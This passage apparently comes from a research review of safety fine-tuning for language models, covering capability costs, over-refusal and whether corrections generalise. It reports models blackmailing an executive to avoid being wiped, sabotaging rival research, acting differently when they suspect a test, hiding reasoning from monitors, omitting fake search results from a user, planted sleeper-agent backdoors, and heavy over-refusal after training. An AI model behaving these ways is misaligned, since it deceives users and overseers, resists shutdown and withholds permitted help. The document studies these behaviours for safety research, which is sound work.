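SafeSteer's best result was on Qwen2.5-7B, where it cut attack success by about two thirds without lowering average capability. (The paper reports an average of 1.48%, but its seven benchmark figures average 1.60%. The result holds either way.) On Llama-3-8B it made almost no improvement, and BFPO was clearly safer at nearly the same capability. All four models refused about 95% or more of these harmful requests before training, so the comparison doesn't test SafeSteer on a model with serious failures.

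Some of the drop in Llama-3-8B's mathematics score after W-DOOR training may be due to a change in formatting, though its coding score also halved. Li and colleagues found that its score for school mathematics fell from 66.3% to 1.4%, but when Niu and colleagues trained the same model with the same method, it fell only from 75.4% to 71.1%. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it appeared in a strict format, and they relaxed this rule for Qwen2.5-7B because it gave misleadingly low scores.

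The table shows results when the model always picks its most likely next token. With ordinary random sampling, SafeSteer reduced capability more noticeably. On Llama-3.2-3B, average capability fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and the score on a harder mathematics test fell from 35.4% to 23.8%. BFPO kept average capability at 60.4 but barely improved safety.

Restricting the loss to certain tokens helps protect the rest of the model, but much of the protection probably comes from training on the model's own responses. Applying the loss to the whole vocabulary lowered the average of the mathematics and coding scores by 0.4 points on Qwen3-4B and 3.9 points on Llama-3.2-3B. Even a loss on 50 tokens updates weights that affect every token.

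Choosing the wrong tokens can make a model much less safe. When Li and colleagues used the original model instead of the teacher to write the responses in the second stage, the set of chosen tokens filled up with line breaks. Training Llama-3-8B on that set raised attack success on one benchmark from 1% to 75%.

On 805 ordinary requests, SafeSteer raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 1.4% to 2.7% and lowered Llama-3-8B's from 1.6% to 1.2%. These requests don't resemble attacks, so they are an easy test of over-refusal.

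SafeSteer doesn't select its 100 training prompts based on whether the model fails on them. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to only 1.8% of test prompts from the same source. At that rate, about two of the 100 training prompts would be failures, and failure-only training would have discarded the others. The gain on that model is therefore evidence for localised updates.

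## Capability costs compared with broad safety training

No published study seems to have tested, under fair conditions, whether failure-only training preserves more capability than broad safety training. A researcher could test this by training two copies of one model, one on its failures and one on a broad mix, and comparing them. Most of the evidence on capability loss comes from studies that compare broad datasets, ways of choosing prompts or targeted fixes, either with each other or with the model before training.

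### What a fair test needs

Both copies must start from the same model, because a dataset that barely reduces one model's capabilities can greatly reduce another's. They must also end up equally safe against attacks that neither has seen. A method that barely changes a model will barely reduce its capabilities, so a high capability score means little if the model still answers a third of harmful requests. One solution is to save each copy at several points during training and compare the capabilities of saved versions with matching attack success rates.

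The two copies should use equal compute, counting the search for failures, which took 320,000 sampled responses in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Researchers often don't match even the amount of training data. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with methods that used training sets of different sizes, so they retrained one of those methods, SafePath, on ThinkSafe's prompts. Its average harm rate was 11.5%, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe, so the size of the training set doesn't explain that difference.

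A third copy, trained on neutral data, shows the effect of fine-tuning by itself, which can be large. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on school mathematics problems, and its rate of harmful responses fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If the training data had also contained some safety examples, a developer without this control would have attributed the drop to them.

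Finally, the test must measure both over-refusal and general capability, because either can suffer without the other.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea that safety training reduces capability back to image classifiers, which became less accurate when researchers trained them to resist adversarial images. Researchers later found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and they called this loss the alignment tax. Some models show no measurable loss after safety training, so the survey goes too far when it defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes.

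Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much capability the reasoning model s1.1-32B lost after safety training. They fine-tuned the whole model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed thought before each refusal, while the other dataset, a sample from SafeChain, has a long chain of thought before each answer.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
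|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these tests than it was before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the test questions. Because the two versions differ so much in safety, these figures don't show which dataset would reduce accuracy less at the same level of safety.

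A model can lose accuracy without becoming safer. On LIMO32B, another reasoning model, training on SafeChain lowered accuracy on GPQA's graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only 1 point and cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that this loss was small because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data.

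The study had no neutral control and didn't measure over-refusal. Part of the fall in harmful answers could be over-refusal, because some of the "harmful" questions are mild. One asks for the "f word" in Spanish, which a language learner might reasonably want to know.

### STAR-1

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, report a much smaller loss of capability from training on a dataset of the same size. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources, covering eight categories of harm, and removed near-duplicates to leave about 41,000. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the safety policy for its category, and the model wrote a chain of thought that applied the policy, followed by an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers reduced these to 1,000 by removing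 examples from the most common sources and categories.

The researchers fine-tuned five models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They did not check whether the model being trained failed on a request, so this is broad safety training, although the dataset is small.

| Model size | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
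| 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Reasoning scores fall by 1.1 points on average, or 1.7 without the 32B model, which improved. Changes this small are hard to tell from noise. One of the five reasoning tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems but makes up a fifth of the average, so a single problem moves a model's average by about 0.7 points.

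Other researchers found larger losses with the same dataset. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compared their own method with STAR-1 on three of these models, using a slightly different set of capability tests. STAR-1 lowered scores by 2.5 points on the 1.5B model, 4.0 on the 7B model and 4.7 on the 14B model. Xie and colleagues measured a loss of 17 points on s1.1-7B. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 answers, which may explain this larger loss. The models in the STAR-1 study had learned from a large amount of DeepSeek-R1's output, while s1.1-7B had learned from only about 1,000 examples, so it may have had to change more to match the STAR-1 answers.

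Over-refusal was a bigger problem for STAR-1 than loss of reasoning ability. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the 7B model refused 35.0% of harmless requests after STAR-1 training, up from 4.7%. Wang and colleagues also saw the problem and added as many as 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones to the dataset. Averaged over two models, this raised the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model didn't refuse from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered safety from 94.0% to 90.3%. Reasoning improved slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%. Broad coverage of harms therefore doesn't prevent over-refusal if every prompt in the dataset is harmful.

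### PolicyAlign

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model from a written safety policy, without example answers. A strong language model first writes harmful requests that would violate the policy. The model being trained then responds to them without seeing the policy, and each update moves its token probabilities towards those of a copy that has the policy in its prompt.

Before training, they choose the requests on which the policy makes the most difference. For each request $x$, the model writes a response $y_S$ without the policy, and the copy writes $y_T$ with it. The score is

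$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}(y_S \mid x) - \bar{\ell}(y_T \mid x)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a response when it doesn't see the policy. A high score means that the model finds the policy-guided response unlikely. This comes close to selecting failures, but no judge checks whether $y_S$ is harmful. A model that already refuses a request, but in different words from the copy, could also get a high score.

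Each cell in the table lists the average attack success rate on four benchmarks, the share of XSTest questions the model answered, and the average accuracy on three capability tests, in that order. The fine-tuning baseline learned from safe answers written by the same model that wrote the requests. GRPO used a reward based on the policy.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
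| None | 19.3% / 92.0% / 24.7% | 31.5% / 94.4% / 43.8% | 23.9% / 96.4% / 51.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 5.6% / 73.2% / 21.3% | 8.0% / 81.6% / 38.0% | 3.7% / 80.0% / 46.7% |
| GRPO | 5.6% / 79.4% / 24.8% | 7.5% / 82.0% / 43.6% | 3.5% / 86.2% / 51.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 4.7% / 90.0% / 24.8% | 7.0% / 88.8% / 44.6% | 3.0% / 90.4% / 52.1% |

This comparison nearly meets the equal-safety condition, since the three methods' attack success rates are within about 1 point of each other on each model. Fine-tuning on another model's answers lowered capability by 3.5 to 5.8 points. GRPO and PolicyAlign, which both train on the model's own responses, lowered it by less than 1 point or not at all. PolicyAlign still increased over-refusal. On the 7B model, the share of XSTest questions without a full answer doubled from 5.6% to 11.2%.

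Wu and colleagues also compared training on selected requests with training on randomly chosen ones, using the 7B model and the same training budget. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 12.4% with selected requests and 25.9% with random ones. On Fortress, another set of adversarial prompts, it was 15.8% and 28.0%. Over-refusal was similar. This is good evidence that choosing requests where the model needs to change makes safety training more efficient. It doesn't show that selection better preserves capability, because the two versions differed greatly in safety and the researchers discuss only safety and over-refusal for this comparison.

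### SAVeR² and moderate difficulty

SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning on prompts of moderate difficulty. After a short warm-up on 100 STAR-1 prompts, the model responds to each candidate prompt several times and GPT-4o scores the responses. Sun and colleagues define difficulty as 1 minus the average score. They drop the easiest prompts and sample the rest with probabilities that follow a bell curve around a target difficulty, which depends on the model's size. This resembles the selection by Gupta and colleagues, who dropped prompts on which the model never or always failed. However, a response can also score badly for being unhelpful or inconsistent, so a difficult prompt doesn't necessarily produce harmful responses.

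The method has two other protections for capability. It mixes in mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems, and it adjusts the safety gradient $g_s$ when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

If $g_s = (1, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 1)$, their inner product is −1, so they conflict and the adjusted gradient is $(1, 0)$. If the inner product is positive or zero, the safety gradient does not change. Like other gradient projections, this method fully protects reasoning on the sampled problems only when steps are very small.

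The results for the 7B model are below. The safety column averages two benchmarks.

| Training | Safe responses | Harmless requests refused | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 4.7% | 65.5% |
| STAR-1 | 94.3% | 35.0% | 61.5% |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 99.0% | 47.7% | 64.8% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 96.1% | 22.3% | Not in the main results |

The main safety scores match those of the version trained without harmless prompts, so the finding of almost no capability loss seems to apply to a model that refuses almost half of the harmless test requests. Although the average loss was small, the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. On the 1.5B and 14B models, average capability rose slightly.

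The experiments provide evidence that the reasoning problems and the gradient adjustment help preserve capability, but not that prompt selection does. Removing the reasoning problems lowered the 7B model's score on MATH-500 from 93.1% to 90.6%, and removing the gradient adjustment lowered it by the same amount. With randomly chosen prompts, the training reward never settled, which is evidence that selection stabilises reinforcement learning.

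### Data quality, response style or breadth?

Better data made models safer but had little effect on their reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared the top-scoring STAR-1 examples with 1,000 with middling scores. On the 7B model, the better examples raised safety from 83.9% to 93.3%, while reasoning was about the same (57.4% and 57.7%). On the 1.5B model, they raised safety by 14 points and reasoning by 1.4.

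The amount of data also had a small effect. Training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples instead of a random 1,000 lowered reasoning scores by 1.3 points on the 1.5B model and 0.9 on the 7B model, and made both a little safer. Because the 1,000 were a random sample, this comparison tests the amount of data, not its breadth.

The evidence is strongest for the style of the responses. When Xie and colleagues kept the same prompts but had s1.1-7B rewrite DirectRefusal in its own words, the model kept 30 more points of reasoning accuracy. The PolicyAlign results also favour the model's own responses at nearly equal safety. Style isn't a complete explanation, because rewriting STAR-1 recovered only 3 points. Training settings probably matter too. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times that of Wang and colleagues, which could explain some of the difference between their results.

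None of these studies varied the breadth of the prompts while keeping the responses, the amount of data and the training method fixed. Training only on failures narrows the range of prompts, so the claim that it preserves capability better than broad training depends on the factor with the least evidence. A developer who trains on a handful of failures paired with stock refusals could easily reduce capability more than one who trains on 1,000 varied prompts with answers in the model's own words.

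### Targeting one failure at a time

Training can also be narrow in what it aims to fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods against ten failures, one at a time:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
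- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, using an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and no answers from a stronger model.

This experiment tested narrow targets, but the agents could train on templates, public datasets and the model's own responses, whether or not the model had failed on the prompts. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 63% also included a KL penalty or ordinary instruction data to protect general ability.

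The best human proposal for reducing deception concentrated training on failures, the prompts where the model had contradicted its own knowledge. The agents' best method didn't select prompts this way and scored higher, but the human researchers had no chance to refine their ideas, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether selecting failures helps.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

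$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further tests kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained model in nearly all audits in which another AI tried to provoke the failure over several turns.

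These gains didn't appear when agents worked on a single benchmark. One method against prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was built for, but widened the gap by 11.9% on another and closed only 2.0% on a third. Chen and colleagues then had three teams work on preventing jailbreaks, each with one benchmark. On average, the winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks they hadn't been optimised for. Working on one benchmark also rewarded refusing more. On HarmBench, the methods that failed an over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

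The capability check was lenient. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval (a test of following instructions) lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop of about 11 points could pass. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, but the GSM8K score of the reward-hacking winner fell by 10 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten, and for five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these IFEval drops could be noise, but it is very unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance, so the targeted fixes did make the models worse at following instructions.

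Over-refusal was the main obstacle in a larger run, in which twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of failure at once in GLM-4-32B. Their score rewarded improvement on all ten. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but failed the over-refusal check. The best accepted model scored 21.6 and only just passed. Of the 73 rejected models, 69 refused too much. A developer who hadn't measured over-refusal would have chosen the model that scored 48.0 and believed that its safety gain had no downside.

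The gap was smaller on Qwen2.5-72B, where the best accepted model scored 38.7 and the best model rejected only for over-refusal scored 42.8. The four highest-scoring models in that run had also become worse at school arithmetic.

One result compares targeted training with a company's full alignment training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 examples aimed at the same ten failures, to train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the released Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The agent had optimised for that audit, which covers only those ten failures, so the comparison probably favours targeted training. It also doesn't cover capability.

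### When a damaged model looks safe

Training can damage a model so badly that its safety score stops being informative. Chen and colleagues warn that a judge rates babble as harmless because it contains nothing objectionable. A broken model may therefore seem very safe to a developer who checks only the attack success rate. In their larger runs, Chen and colleagues count a response as degenerate if it has fewer than three words or if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct. They reject models that give degenerate responses significantly more often than the original model.

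A judge can also make the opposite mistake and mark a harmless response as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and some of the models then answered everything with one letter or one word. When asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, one model replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked the reply as unsafe. After multiple-choice training, the measured rate of harmful responses from Qwen-3-4B rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, although many of the flagged responses were meaningless.

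A safety method can then seem to improve safety by repairing the model's writing. SafeLoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to protect safety, reduced the 48.7% to 4.5%. It also made the responses more coherent, so part of this reduction may not reflect improved safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, in their case GPT-2, predicts a text, and incoherent text usually scores high. A model that repeats one phrase endlessly can still score low because repetition is easy to predict, so it helps to also count distinct words.

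They also found that the choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion about safety. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. Two models that look equally safe on one benchmark may differ on another, so a fair comparison should match them on several.

### How far each study falls short

None of the studies in the table trained one copy of a model on its failures and another on a broad mix. The last column lists what else each one lacks.

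| Study | What it compared | What else it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | The hardest failures, random failures and neutral data | Capability tests |
| Yin and colleagues (FATE) | Repaired failures and variants of the method | Equal safety |
| Peng and colleagues (RePO) | Penalties on each violation and on the average | Equal safety, neutral control, over-refusal and capability tests |
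| Li and colleagues (SafeSteer) | A loss on 50 tokens and five other methods | Equal safety, neutral control, a demanding over-refusal test |
| Huang and colleagues | Two safety datasets | Equal safety, equal compute, neutral control, over-refusal test |
| Wang and colleagues (STAR-1) | STAR-1 and SafeChain | Equal safety, neutral control |
| Wu and colleagues (PolicyAlign) | Selected and random requests, and several training methods | Neutral control, and equal safety between selected and random requests |
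| Sun and colleagues (SAVeR²) | Reinforcement learning on selected prompts and other safety methods | Equal safety, neutral control |
| Chen and colleagues | Targeted fixes and untrained models | Equal safety, neutral control, a sensitive capability test |

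## Whether the correction reaches untrained situations

The failures a developer collects cover only some of the situations in which a model could go wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied in *Teaching Claude Why* whether correcting one kind of failure in Anthropic's models also corrected others.

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, like those of other developers, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and learns that an executive plans to wipe the model. It also finds evidence that he is having an affair. It sometimes threatens to expose him unless he cancels the plan. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they offer the model an easy opportunity to do something wrong. Kutasov and colleagues used three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, sabotage of a competing AI's research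 and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge model selected about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant had not taken the unethical option, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, although every example showed the right action in a situation much like the test.

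Changing the responses worked much better. While generating them, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, as Lee and colleagues did for ThinkSafe. The assistant still declined the bait, but it was more likely to reason about its ethical obligations. In one transcript, it recognises that altering performance data would mean falsifying records, objects that the comparison is unfair and decides to raise the problem through proper channels. Training on such responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data cut it to about 1%.

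| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, safe responses with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first dataset may have had so little effect because it mostly trained the model on what it already did. Claude Sonnet 4 declined the bait in nearly four out of five test runs before this training, and the filter kept only responses in which the model declined it.

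Claude generated the scenarios to resemble a known failure, and the researchers did not select the ones on which Claude Sonnet 4 had failed, so none of this was failure-only training. Training on repaired versions of the model's own failed runs might have beaten the 15% result, because every example would have corrected a mistake the model had made. But those examples would have covered at least as narrow a range of situations, so there would be the same doubt about whether the correction carries over to others.

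### Advice on somebody else's dilemma

In the last dataset in the table, the user, not the assistant, faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains what the decision depends on and suggests letting the system act alone only when its actions are easy to reverse. The assistant has no tools and nothing at stake, whereas in the honeypots it acts on its own and often faces shutdown.

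Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment audit, in which an AI investigator probes a model in many scenarios. Training on the test-like data had not reduced misbehaviour on that audit.

One of the researchers' experiments suggests that the quality of the answers in the advice dataset mattered far more than the advice format. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote every response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no training. The test-like data never went through the same rewriting, so the comparison doesn't establish that data works better when it is less like the test.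 Test-like data might have done as well if it had been rewritten too.

### Losing the test as a detector

A honeypot test is useful because a model's behavior in a few scenarios can indicate how it would behave in many untested ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of honeypots and 20% of other high-stakes situations, and training on honeypot-like cases lowers these rates to 1% and 18%, respectively. Before training, the test gave a fair estimate of the wider risk. After training, the developer sees a rate of 1% even though the model is almost as dangerous as before in other high-stakes situations.

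Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model for safety only where it fails could make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues' agents worked on one jailbreak benchmark at a time, their work made almost no difference on other benchmarks.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on synthetic honeypots. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model then took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 prompts from the honeypot suite. Yet Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaves in situations far from that training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored more than 50% better for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's broad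 audit than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, although other changes in training could explain that.

Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak, where they consider direct training sensible. The distinction depends on whether the failing cases are the whole problem. A developer who patches one jailbreak template mostly wants that template to stop working, and can test many variations of it. Blackmail in a test scenario about a made-up company, by contrast, matters mainly as a sign of what the model might do elsewhere.

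### When the model recognises the test

A correction can also fail to generalise because the model has learned when to behave well. The best-known demonstration is the 2024 "sleeper agents" work by Hubinger and colleagues, summarised in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). They trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to pursue a harmful goal. The trigger could be as innocuous as a date. The harmful behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, these experiments show that safety training can miss a conditional failure, not that models develop such failures by themselves.

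A milder version of the problem appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, without a planted trigger. Anthropic gave early snapshots of the model to the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and both found that it commented on being tested more often than earlier models did.

| Tester | What it counted | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unprompted comments about being in an evaluation | 16.6% | 3.5% (Sonnet 4), 1.6% (Opus 4.1) |
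| Apollo Research | Unambiguous references to being tested | 58% | 22% (Opus 4.1) |

When the UK institute asked the models directly whether a scenario was a test or a real deployment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors, but it brought up the possibility of a test far more often. Anthropic did not fully understand why. It expected the cause to be its expanded safety training, which covered behaviours similar to those in the tests, and it found similar remarks in transcripts from that training.

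There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Apollo Research found no strategic deception in its tasks, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models. But in at least some cases, the model was more honest when its reasoning showed strong awareness of being tested, so Apollo could not rule out that awareness explained part of the low rate. When Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested, misaligned behaviour rose moderately.

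However, Anthropic saw no sharp difference between the model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour when Anthropic's own staff used it. Anthropic ran a monitor on about 10% of the model's actions in internal coding work and found no increase in concerning behaviour over earlier models. This is reassuring about ordinary work, but it is weak evidence about blackmail because coding rarely gives the model an opportunity for it.

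### Removing the test-like training

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the kinds of training it suspected of increasing test awareness, including every scenario that resembled a honeypot. It relied instead on data in which users bring the model difficult ethical problems. The model's system card describes the outcome as a partial success.

An early snapshot of the model commented less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested a preview of the model and found that it was occasionally unsure whether it was in a safety evaluation but rarely certain. However, its awareness of being tested rose again during training, and the finished model was about level with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic hypothesizes that the replacement data had a similar side effect. Some of it taught the model to think about why a user might send a given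 prompt, and one possible reason is that the user is testing the model.

This awareness did seem to influence behaviour less. When Anthropic inhibited the relevant internal representations in Claude Opus 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased only slightly, and only in a few settings. The steering methods and tests differed somewhat from those used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are not directly comparable. They suggest that removing test-like training makes good behaviour depend less on recognising a test, even if the model recognises tests just as often.

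The issue has persisted in later models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 mentions being tested more often than Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Mythos, although one of Anthropic's audit tools suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates test awareness, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down. Such monitoring may be missing more over time, since Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Fewer remarks about tests could therefore mean that a model suspects tests less often, or only that it mentions its suspicions less.

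### A side effect of training against planted instructions

The effects of targeted training can also spread to situations where nobody wants them. Anthropic trains Claude to ignore planted instructions in tool outputs. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.5, an automated auditor gave fake search results to a snapshot of the model. The results reported that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability research in the middle of a scandal. The model didn't mention these results, which the user could not see, and instead wrote a cheerful summary of recent progress from its existing knowledge.

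Anthropic found two relevant features in the model's internal activations, one associated with ignoring planted instructions and another with holding back one's true thoughts. The same pattern appeared in several training transcripts, including one where the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. When the researchers had the model comment on the search transcript from outside its usual role, it raised the concern in 12 of 30 samples that the silence could be uncooperative or deceptive.

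The model was right that the search results were fake, so it had good reason not to repeat them as fact. But it should not have left the user with a false account of the search. A test that only checks whether the model follows planted instructions would count this run as a success. The auditor found only two such omissions, and Anthropic found no sign of broader deception in the model. Still, the example shows why tests after a correction need to cover more than the corrected behaviour.

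### How far the test is from the training cases

Tests outside the training distribution vary widely in how far they are from it, though researchers often describe a test as simply inside or outside. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. A familiar kind of fork from a new angle is an easy test. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but lies between familiar cases. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much further away. In safety training, a reworded version of a known jailbreak is like the familiar fork from a new angle, while an agent's decision about its own shutdown may be like the wooden fork if the training contained only chat.

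The essay proposes broadening both the kinds of decision in the training data and the contexts in which those decisions arise. It offers no experiments, but Kutasov and colleagues tested broadening the contexts. Their existing reinforcement learning environments consisted mostly of harmful chat requests. The team left the requests unchanged, varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. Mixing these environments into the training gave a small but significant improvement on the honeypots, although the training still involved no autonomous work. A failure-only dataset could be broadened in the same way with little extra work, by placing each failure in several contexts.

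There is also a more general reason to expect narrow corrections to behave strangely. The essay *Narrow finetuning is different* concerns safety experiments that train a model on one specific type of data, and it identifies three problems:

- **Underspecification:** the loss covers little of the model's behaviour, so the rest can change unchecked.
- **Salience:** the model may overuse the concepts it was trained on and bring them up where they don't belong.
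- **Fragility:** the new behaviour may disappear in a different context.

One of its authors had trained models to believe false facts and found that they mentioned those facts in loosely related conversations. Informal checks of the models' internal activations suggested that the facts were present even before a relevant question. Mixing generic text into the training data made the facts less prominent without removing the belief. Failure-only training similarly leads models to refuse harmless prompts, because a concept from training (danger) affects requests where it isn't relevant.

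A commenter objected that every stage of training after the first is narrow, including those leading companies use. The reply was that narrowness is a matter of degree, and that research experiments are narrower still. Results from small experiments may therefore exaggerate how fragile a correction would be inside a large, varied training run. But a developer who adds a short failure-only stage at the end of training is close to the conditions of those experiments.

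Lindsey similarly writes that full-scale alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues report a result consistent with this. In their research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model then treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about fictional AIs before its safety training.

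### Does broad material do better?

If narrow corrections generalise badly, broad material about good conduct might generalise better. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The documents also taught the constitution's contents better than chats containing the same information.

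OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens about AIs choosing well in risky scenarios. It trained a second copy on text about AIs choosing badly and skipped this stage for a third. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

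On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. The differences mostly faded on less similar tests. In chat, the copy with bad examples did about as well as the one with good examples, and both matched or beat the third copy. On agent tasks, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. These tasks included tests for covert rule-breaking that Apollo Research had used in a 2025 study with OpenAI.

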